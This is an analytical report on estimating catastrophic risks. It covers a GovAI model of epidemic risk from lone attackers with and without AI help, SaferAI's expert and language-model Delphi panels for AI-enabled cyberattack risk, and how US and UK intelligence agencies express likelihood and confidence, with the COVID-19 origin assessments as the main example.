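Righetti illustrated averages for reviewers with a hypothetical epidemic that had a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is 1,045,000 deaths, and 96% of it comes from the 10 million case. (Righetti's text gives 1.4 million, an arithmetic slip.) Someone who left out that case as too unlikely would estimate 45,000 deaths, or 50,000 after rescaling the other two probabilities to total 100%.

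The largest events also raise the average for real epidemics. Most of the historical studies and forecasts that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Without events that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100 million was much less likely than a long historical series suggests. Righetti settled on 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

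Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000 "expected deaths". That figure is the simulation's median, whereas expected deaths normally means the average over all possible outcomes. A lognormal distribution with the same median and range (146 to 35,000) has a mean of about 8,000. So even if the model is right, the published figure is about four times too low for a government comparing risks by average lives lost.

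### What changes if AI helps

The main AI scenario assumes that in future trials, AI raises graduates' rate of technical success by 10 percentage points within three months, and graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Technical success, PhDs | 20% | 40% |
| Technical success, graduates | 1% | 11% |
| Technical success, everyone else | 0.1% | 1% |
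| Attempts per million a year, graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attempts per million a year, everyone else | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Capable people, median | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual risk of an epidemic, median | 0.15% | About 1.0% |
| 90% range for that risk | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |

(The baseline for everyone else is 0.05% in one of Righetti's tables and 0.1% in others.)

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely attempt an attack. Graduates replace PhDs as the main source of risk.

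The obstacle figures don't change, even though help with planning is half of the scenario, because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI makes the obstacles easier to overcome, but the people who now pass the technical step are less exceptional than those who could pass it before, and would do worse at the next step without AI's help.

The scenario also doubles the rate at which people outside the PhD group attempt attacks, on the assumption that easier attacks would tempt more people. No trial could confirm this, but multiplying the summary table's inputs by hand gives a risk of 1.4% with the doubling and 0.8% without it. The DHS event tree's main weakness is its handling of attackers who adapt. The doubling is an attempt to address this, but Righetti has to choose how strongly attackers respond.

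Righetti puts the difference between the two columns at 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion at the US government's value of $8.75 million per life. These figures are again medians. The fitted means are about 8,000 deaths at baseline and 58,000 in the scenario, a difference worth more than $400 billion.

In a more severe scenario, AI also helps an attacker find a more dangerous virus. The annual risk rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but the median death toll rises from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, because Righetti assumes that each epidemic would kill four times as many people on average.

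The figures for both scenarios assume a gain in technical success that Active Site's 2025 trial didn't find, even with a simpler virus.

### What the reviewers' agreement is worth

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts with differing published views, and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. The reviewers gave a range for every input, saw the model's results from their answers, and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from those results. Their median for the annual risk was 0.1%, with a range from 0.01% to 1%. In the AI scenario, the median rose to 0.6%, with a range from 0.1% to 3.3%.

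These figures are close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%, but not independent of them. Before estimating the inputs, the reviewers read a draft that set out Righetti's evidence and reasoning. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own. Righetti also contacted reviewers whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between informing reviewers and anchoring them.

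The model also shares people and data with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. Righetti co-wrote the survey, used its answers as evidence for several inputs, and recruited the five superforecasters from its respondents.

Several of the experts and superforecasters who reviewed the draft pointed out the link between technical skill and getting past obstacles, and Righetti changed the estimates. In the AI scenario, the experts' median estimate of the number of capable people was 350,000, about a third of Righetti's 981,000. The draft probably anchored them to his figure, so their disagreement is more informative than their agreement, and they might have gone lower still if they hadn't seen it.

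Individual estimates can also differ widely even when medians are similar. On some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The experts' median risk tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while their median for annual deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. As in the 2025 survey, group medians can be inconsistent with each other even when each person's answers are consistent.

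The review is evidence that informed readers found the reasoning tolerable, but weaker evidence that the risk is near 0.15%. Righetti asked the reviewers for quick guesses before they read the evidence on each input. Comparing those guesses with their final answers would show how much the draft changed their estimates.

The original survey is a somewhat more independent check. Its respondents hadn't seen the model, and Righetti reports not knowing their median of 0.3% when making the 0.15% estimate. The survey also counted laboratory accidents and attacks by states and large groups, so its figure should be higher. But two estimates this uncertain could easily be within a factor of two of each other by chance.

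### Whether taking the problem apart helps

Breaking the risk into parts exposes contradictions that a single number would hide. If 10 in every million PhDs made a serious attempt each year, as the survey's median answer implied, the model's 22,000 capable PhDs alone would create an epidemic risk of 4.4% a year. That is about 15 times the survey's median estimate of 0.3% for all human-caused epidemics. The two medians may come from different people, but many respondents probably never compared their answers, and the model doesn't show which answer they should change.

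The model also shows where further research would help. Righetti found that raising only the graduates' technical success to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their rate of trying to one per million left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000. People who disagree about the danger from AI can therefore use the model to check whether they differ on what novices can do or on how many would try.

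The National Academies committee that reviewed the DHS event tree said that all uncertainty, whether it comes from judgement or data, must eventually be expressed as probabilities for use in decisions. Righetti's model does this with a handful of inputs that a reader can inspect and change, while the event tree needed thousands of inputs for each agent.

The drawback is that the model multiplies several guesses. If five inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the factor is 32. Righetti also warned the reviewers that the total can come out too low because people forget that anyone who reaches a later step has already passed the earlier ones. One reviewer thought the process would compound any errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I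 work through".

The model also leaves out states, large groups, accidents, theft and weapons that don't spread from person to person. It focuses on AI that spreads existing skills to more people, although it assumes some help for PhDs. Experts in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) were also concerned about specialised biological tools that could extend what already capable attackers can do. Because the model starts by counting lone individuals, it can't account for a well-funded team becoming more dangerous.

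For this reason Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. That would be right if the estimate for lone attackers were sound. But if the true rate of attempts is closer to the appendix's figure than to the main text's, the risk from lone attackers could be far below 0.15%, and adding the missing branches might not bring the total up to that level. Tests of AI models can't measure the rate of attempts. Government agencies with unpublished records of foiled plots are best placed to narrow the estimate.

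## Expert panels and panels of language models in AI risk models

Righetti personally chose the final value of every input in the GovAI model. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk modelling, published a method that leaves most of those choices to panels of experts, and to language models where experts are scarce. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

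1. Choose a few scenarios to represent the whole range of risks, each with its own attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose an indicator of AI skill, such as a benchmark score.
5. Ask experts what each value would be if AI reached a given score.
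6. Carry the experts' uncertainty through to a range for the total, using Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step gives a value for each level of AI skill, so when a new AI system comes out, an analyst can use its score to look up the value instead of convening another panel. This saves a lot of work, but it is only reliable if the score still means what the experts thought it meant. Active Site's trial suggests it may not, because o3 gave novices little or no help in the laboratory even though it had matched top virologists on a written test.

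### How a Delphi panel works

For the fifth step, SaferAI used a form of Delphi, a method for collecting expert judgments that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts privately give estimates and reasons, read a facilitator's anonymous summary, and revise their estimates, repeating the process until the answers settle. Because the experts don't know who said what, a famous expert gets no extra weight, but a good argument from an outlier can still persuade the others.

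SaferAI chose IDEA, the two-round version from the reef study, and weighted all experts equally rather than by past performance. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, which is a long time in AI.

### Nine experts, then a language model

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. They convened human experts for only one, in which criminals use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small companies. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part.

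The experts estimated ten values at each of five levels of AI skill. Each level was defined by a hacking task, and the experts had to assume that the AI could solve that task and nothing harder. They gave 50 estimates per round, each with a range, a confidence level and a reason. Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another gave the same estimate at all five levels.

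For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five invented cybersecurity experts, or personas. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, which allowed a comparison with the nine experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of counts and sums of money were up to 70% lower. The experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

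In two scenarios the computed risk fell when attackers had current AI. The model's stated reason was that AI tools might get in these attackers' way, which is possible. But it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and that alone can lower an average. For counts and sums of money, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

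Suppose the baseline is most likely 10 attacks a year, with a range from 0 to 100, which gives an average of 23. If the model's estimate is that AI raises the most likely number to 12 and narrows the range to between 5 and 25, the average drops to 13. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems wise.

### How the answers become a total

The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each probability depends on the quantities that feed into it. If all the steps of an attack must succeed, the network multiplies their probabilities, as the DHS event tree did. It can also allow for alternative ways of completing a step. If two independent ways each have a 30% chance of working, there is a 51% chance that at least one works, so a modeller who overlooks one will underestimate the risk.

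Each run of the simulation uses one expert, chosen at random, and draws every value from that expert's ranges. Keeping each expert's answers together affects the result. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 20% chance of success while another gives each 80%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. Averaging their answers for each step first would give 50% × 50%, or 25%.

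This doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors in the inputs. The benchmark score links an expert's values to some extent, but otherwise the computer draws each value independently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, says that most current risk models assume independence, which modelers can rarely justify. Ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be correlated, so asking about each pair would nearly double the 50 questions experts already have to answer.

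### Panels made up entirely of language models

Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in the Delphi process, including the facilitator, with language models. Most of their results come from panels of five personas run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on numbers they could check. The panels saw how well various AI agents had done on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the score of one agent that had been left out. The two models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Their stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became little better than noise. The models had evidently relied on knowing which AI systems are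 stronger, so their accuracy on this test is little evidence of whether they can predict what criminals will do.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts, including the ransomware study. The table gives the median answers for the most capable AI.

| | Baseline without AI | Nine experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
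| Attempts per attacker a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts a year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The models' probabilities were again close to the experts', but Claude Opus 4.1's estimates implied 13 times as many attempts as the experts' did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower estimates of such quantities than the same nine experts, so analysts can't correct the mismatch by always adjusting language models' estimates upwards.

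Another of the studies had asked two human panels how much AI would help someone write malware. The panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. That closeness is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 was accurate, because two panels that disagree so much can't both be accurate themselves. In the third study, on melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median.

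The estimates depended more on the language model than on the personas. In the first round of the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the models received the facilitator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Agreement among the personas therefore doesn't show that another model would give similar estimates. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models.

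One disagreement came from the wording of a question. According to the ransomware worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The experts started from $550,000 when estimating the average ransom. In each panel of language models, four of the five personas started from 30% of that figure, or $165,000, which is a reasonable reading if the average includes victims who pay nothing. The fifth Claude persona started from the higher figure, then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every persona started near $550,000.

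They found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works towards its answer. Claude's written reasons never mentioned the calculation, so an auditor who read only those would have missed it.

### Estimating a rate is different from forecasting an event

One forecasting question is whether a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and people should know the answer by 2029. SaferAI's experts instead estimate rates under assumptions, such as how often criminals with a certain level of skill would succeed if their AI could solve a certain task. No single event can show whether such an estimate is correct, since a successful attack is compatible with a rate of 5% or 50%. Analysts can also change the assumptions and ask as many times as they like.

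Experience can still test an estimated rate if the events it describes are common enough. If ten attacks all failed, that would favour a 5% success rate over a 50% rate by about 600 to 1, as long as the attackers and their AI matched the assumptions. If there have been no attacks, there is no track record from which to judge the success rate.

Success at forecasting is only indirect evidence that language models can estimate such rates. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasting systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters on world events. Researchers can find and correct errors in those forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that their tests can expose a bad estimator but can't prove that a plausible estimate is right, because nobody can observe the quantity being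 estimated.

### Cheap answers and shared mistakes

The main advantage of a panel of language models is that analysts can rerun it quickly and cheaply. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11. Analysts can therefore try several wordings of a question before asking experts, or test which piece of evidence changes the answer.

But running the panel more often adds little independent evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different language models. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

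n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2. (The paper gives 1.3, which is actually the limit for an infinite number of such models.) Personas that share one model are probably even more alike. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same one.

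Human experts share mistakes too. Every group of forecasters overestimated the novices in Active Site's trial. But experts have at least had different careers, and some know things that nobody has published.

A language model learns about a risk mostly from published text. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether their two main models had memorised the scores on one benchmark. When asked to recall the scores without any context, the models were off by 13 to 19 points, far more than in the actual exercise, so memorisation alone doesn't explain their accuracy there. Lorenz and Fritz couldn't rule out memorisation for the ice-sheet study, which came out before the models' training data ended.

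The same problem could easily arise with epidemics. The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year have been public since 2025, and newer language models have probably learned them. If a panel of such models gives 0.3%, it may only be reproducing the survey's estimate, so its answer should not count as an independent estimate. Running the same questions on a model whose training data ended before the survey was published would help show whether this had happened.

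### What carries over to biological attacks

The procedure carries over to biology fairly well, but the attack data it needs are missing. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used SaferAI's method to look for common thresholds, meaning levels of danger at which every AI company would have to strengthen its safeguards. For cyberattacks, they proposed acting once an AI system can complete an entire simulated attack on a company network. They couldn't set a threshold for biology because no attack data exist for the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. They call their estimates for each stage of an attack "structured expert priors", meaning organised opinion. They argue that better elicitation could improve these opinions, but that they can't be validated against attacks that have never happened.

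That is right about whole attacks, though laboratory trials such as Active Site's can test some of their parts. Murray and colleagues also point out in their methodology paper that the lack of biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. But the limit applies to the product of all the inputs, so even a very high estimate for one stage can be consistent with the lack of attacks if few people attempt one.

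The number of people who would attempt an attack is also the quantity that language models seem least likely to help estimate. It was the most uncertain input in Righetti's model, and language models probably haven't seen the unpublished government records that could reduce the uncertainty. In the ransomware study, language models disagreed most about counts of this kind.

Anterola and colleagues describe a possible biological threshold. It would trigger safeguards if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, AI multiplied an attacker's chance of success by at least a set factor, such as two, and the gains came from the stages that now stop most attackers. Under such a rule, the experts' uncertainty matters as well as their best guess. Suppose two panels both think AI multiplies the chance by 1.4, but one puts the 90th percentile at 2.5 and the other at 1.8. Only the first panel's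 answer would trigger the safeguards. A panel of language models that gives overly narrow ranges could therefore delay them.

A project for the European Union may produce better biological estimates. The code of practice under the EU AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define the term and that experts disagree about what qualifies. The European Commission's AI Office therefore has no ready-made method to adopt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help in six lots, one on CBRN risks.

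A consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI among the subcontractors (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Over three years, the consortium is to hold workshops with the AI Office, produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and test AI systems. SecureBio will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test and studies that compare AI systems with human experts (SecureBio, 2026).

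In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still described the consortium's work to elicit biological estimates as active research. They knew of no published exercise that covered every stage of an attack, compared the results with a baseline without AI, and had been validated across AI companies. The consortium's eventual estimates won't be fully independent of earlier ones, because SecureBio's test supplied the condition behind the 1.5% forecast and Righetti built the lone-attacker model at GovAI.

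## Likelihood and confidence words in intelligence and government risk assessments

SaferAI's models produce numbers, but intelligence agencies usually report their estimates in words, using one term for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is. The best public example is the US agencies' long disagreement about where COVID-19 came from. The evidence about this past event is as patchy as the evidence about future attacks, and the pandemic's origin also affects estimates of the base rate of human-caused epidemics.

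### Two scales for two questions

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. The directive lists seven likelihood terms with percentage ranges, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts separately rate their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which may include the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

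The directive never defines high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, explained how it used the terms in a 2007 report on Iran's nuclear programme. Low confidence meant, roughly, that the information was doubtful or too fragmentary to support solid conclusions, or that analysts had serious concerns about the sources. Other agencies had their own criteria. According to a 2019 internal critique that ODNI later released (National Intelligence University, 2024), all of them looked mainly at the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The critique also suggests that analysts choose "moderate" by default.

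A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. That failure was one reason Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty.

### Nine opinions on the origin of COVID-19

In 2021 President Biden gave the agencies 90 days to reassess whether the virus had reached people from an infected animal or through a laboratory incident. The table shows their positions then and in two later updates.

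| | Natural origin | Laboratory incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies, all with low confidence | One agency, with moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | FBI and Department of Energy | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | FBI, Department of Energy and CIA (the CIA with low confidence) | One agency |

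All the agencies considered both a natural origin and a laboratory incident plausible. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) describes a two-day exercise in which analysts checked each intelligence report against both explanations. Most reports fitted either one, and the analysts did not believe the rest. Evidence that is equally probable under both explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change people's opinions. The arguments for each explanation were more about base rates than about what happened in 2019. Those who favoured a natural origin pointed to earlier outbreaks that began in animals, and to the many hunters, farmers and merchants who handle animals. The one agency that favoured a laboratory incident, which press reports later identified as the FBI, emphasised the inherent risks of the coronavirus research in Wuhan.

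The assessment also shows how hard the directive is to follow. Its summary says that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered", which combines the two scales in one sentence, as the directive forbids. The main text repeats the judgement without "probably". The summary also states that Chinese officials had no advance knowledge of the virus, while the main text says they probably had none. ODNI (2021) published the summary two months before the full text, so early readers saw only the firmer claim about the officials.

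One reason the assessment gave for its low confidence was that the opposing explanation was also plausible. But the likelihood should already reflect that plausibility, so the agencies seem to have counted the same doubt twice.

ODNI (2023), a report that Congress ordered, shows that the Department of Energy had come to share the FBI's view, "although for different reasons". The report gives no confidence levels for either side. Newspapers had reported a few months earlier that the department had low confidence in its new view.

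The CIA changed its position on the origin of COVID-19 in January 2025. It had said for years that it couldn't reach a conclusion, but in the last weeks of the Biden administration its director, William Burns, asked analysts for a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. They decided, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* quotes a National Intelligence Council memo from the same month saying the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position". News reports at the time said the change did not come from new intelligence.

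The change may therefore have been small. With only two explanations, "more likely" means any probability above 50%. Analysts who put one explanation at 52% could have declined to choose in 2023 and chosen it in 2025 without changing their estimate. The directive's own terms would have been more precise, because "roughly even chance" covers 45% to 55% and "likely" covers 55% to 80%.

The same memo says that two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting. ODNI redacted the agencies' names and the content of the reporting.

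Readers also can't convert the five-to-three tally into a probability. The agencies saw much of the same intelligence, so their votes aren't independent, and each agency could be anywhere from barely persuaded to almost certain.

### What became of "low confidence"

Klepper (2025), in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported for the Associated Press that the CIA had low confidence in its finding, and explained that this suggested weak, inconclusive or contradictory evidence. Other outlets left out the confidence level. The Daily Mail's headline, for example, was "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated misleading.

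Within a week the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called a laboratory origin "the confirmable truth". The Washington Examiner's *Lab leak confirmation ends the era of noble COVID-19 lies* mentions the low confidence in its text but has "confirmation" in its headline. That spring a White House web page presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic, and the president's budget request stated that several intelligence agencies had confirmed it.

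By June 2026 ODNI had dropped the confidence label. Its *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accuses the former health official Anthony Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments, refers to "the virus' lab-leak origins" as a fact, without giving a confidence level or saying which agencies agree. The documents released with it included a 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the assessment argued that the Wuhan institute had the means for a lab leak but did not conclude that one had occurred.

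Outsiders still can't check what changed the agencies' minds. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more records.

Readers could also err in the other direction and take "low confidence" to mean that the CIA thinks a laboratory origin is improbable, although the CIA said the opposite. The mistake is easy to make because, in ordinary English, someone with "low confidence" that a train will arrive on time expects it to be late.

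### How readers turn words into numbers

In 1951 Sherman Kent, a founder of CIA analysis, found that his colleagues had understood the same likelihood phrase in very different ways. His office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

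Ten years later, the US military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance" of success. They put the chance at about 30%, but Kennedy apparently understood it to be higher. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts this story and describes studies in which ordinary readers also interpreted such phrases differently. In one set of results, the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Interpretations also depend on the event being described. Most people thought "a good chance" of being assaulted meant a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain.

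An official scale helps only if readers see its ranges as they read the text. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the terms in Directive 203 on 924 people in a 2019 online experiment. When the text gave only the words, an average of 32% of participants' interpretations matched the official range. Putting the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%. Offering the ranges in a pop-up or a separate table made little difference compared with the words alone, presumably because few people looked at them.

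David Budescu and colleagues found a similar effect in 2014 when they showed sentences from climate reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so "very likely" seemed less likely and "very unlikely" seemed more likely. Again, adding numbers to the text brought readers closer to the intended meaning. This error could be very large for a rare attack. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 20% when the analyst meant 0.3% overestimates the risk by a factor of about 67.

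These experiments tested likelihood words. They don't show how people read "low confidence", for which the directive gives no correct answer to score against.

### Whether analysts can do better than seven words

In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving each judgement a percentage for its likelihood and a letter for confidence in the source material, but soon ended the trial.

In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 probability forecasts by analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit. They found the forecasts very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and very well calibrated. This is the best evidence on the usual objection to using numbers, which is that analysts aren't accurate enough to justify them. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, especially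 on the questions that mattered most for policy.

In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst takes the opposite view, arguing that seven bands are too many and proposing four. Of the thousands of assessments this analyst wrote or edited, only a tiny share used the directive's framework. The analyst also complains that the scale demands precision to within five percentage points, but only the two end bands are that narrow, and "likely" covers 25 points.

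Forecasting data support using more precise probabilities when forecasters are skilled. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10 percentage points made them significantly less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained information. Rounding may reduce ordinary analysts' accuracy less.

However, the rounding studies used the Brier score, which changes very little when small probabilities are rounded. They therefore provide little evidence about how much accuracy is lost with a coarse bottom band, the band that matters most for CBRN attacks. Rounding a correct estimate of 0.3% up to 3%, the middle of the directive's bottom band, would worsen the expected score by only about 0.0007.

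### The bottom of the scale

British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, has its own terms. The table shows the nearest equivalents side by side.

| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
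| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% or more | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

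The UK yardstick leaves gaps between its bands, so an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to round it. The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "exceptionally unlikely" is also "unlikely". A 15% risk is "very unlikely" on the US intelligence scale and "unlikely" on the IPCC's.

The experts' estimate of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 falls below the American scale, which starts at 1%. In practice an analyst would have to write "almost no chance", the same words they would use for 0.01%, 1.5% or 4%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, and biorisk experts put it at 1%. Both estimates would have been reported as "almost no chance", although one is a hundred times the other. For an event that would kill a million people, those two probabilities mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. Precision is just as valuable at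 the top of the scale, but few people ask an agency to distinguish 99% from 99.99%.

The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the emergencies the government plans for, separates low probabilities much more finely. Since 2023 it has used five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. Each rating applies to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and the Register lists smaller, medium and larger CBRN attacks as separate risks. The ratings cover two years for malicious acts and five years for accidents and natural hazards.

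Righetti writes that AI help with laboratory work and planning could move the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker into a more worrying category on a framework like the Register. An annual risk of 0.15% is 0.3% over two years, which falls in the Register's second band, while the AI scenario's 1.0% becomes 2% and falls in the third. His estimate is for attacks anywhere in the world, though an epidemic could easily reach Britain. On the American scale both risks would be "almost no chance". The Register's bottom band has no lower limit, so risks of 0.1% and 0.001% both fall in it.

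The IPCC's approach to confidence is more useful. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies and experts as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels. Righetti uses the evidence and agreement ratings in a table of the obstacles a lone attacker would face. The two ratings show why confidence is low. If the evidence is limited but everyone agrees, the experts may all be repeating the same guess. If there is plenty of evidence but little agreement, as with some of the COVID-19 arguments, more of the same evidence may not help.

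### Unlikely in two different ways

Likelihood and confidence can combine in four ways.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Flu will kill more than 1,000 Americans next year | COVID-19 came from a laboratory (the CIA's view) |
| Low likelihood | A particular airline flight will crash | A human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028 |

Decades of records support both judgements in the high-confidence column. The epidemic forecast depends on widely differing opinions.

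The National Intelligence University's critique argues that some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense, such as "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment". This example is absurd, because invasions are rare and only strong evidence could make one almost certain on a given day. But an analyst with no sources in Sylvania could sensibly say, with low confidence, that it almost certainly won't invade tomorrow, because the rarity of invasions is enough to make the probability low. Most judgements that a CBRN attack is very unlikely also rest on the rarity of such attacks, not on knowledge of anyone's plans.

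Such a judgement can deserve more concern than an equally low estimate backed by good evidence. Suppose two kinds of attack each have a 1% chance of happening next year and would each do $100 billion of damage. Analysts know the first risk well. For the second, they think there is a 90% chance that the risk is only 0.1% and a 10% chance that some group has made a breakthrough, which would raise it to 9.1%. The weighted average of these two possibilities is also 1%.

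Reliably preventing either kind of attack would cost $3 billion. Neither precaution is worth buying today, because the expected damage from each kind is $1 billion. But an investigation that could establish whether a group had made the breakthrough would be worth up to $610 million. It would have a one in ten chance of finding that the risk was 9.1%, and the government could then spend $3 billion to avoid $9.1 billion of expected damage. Investigating the first kind of attack is worth nothing, because no finding would change the decision.

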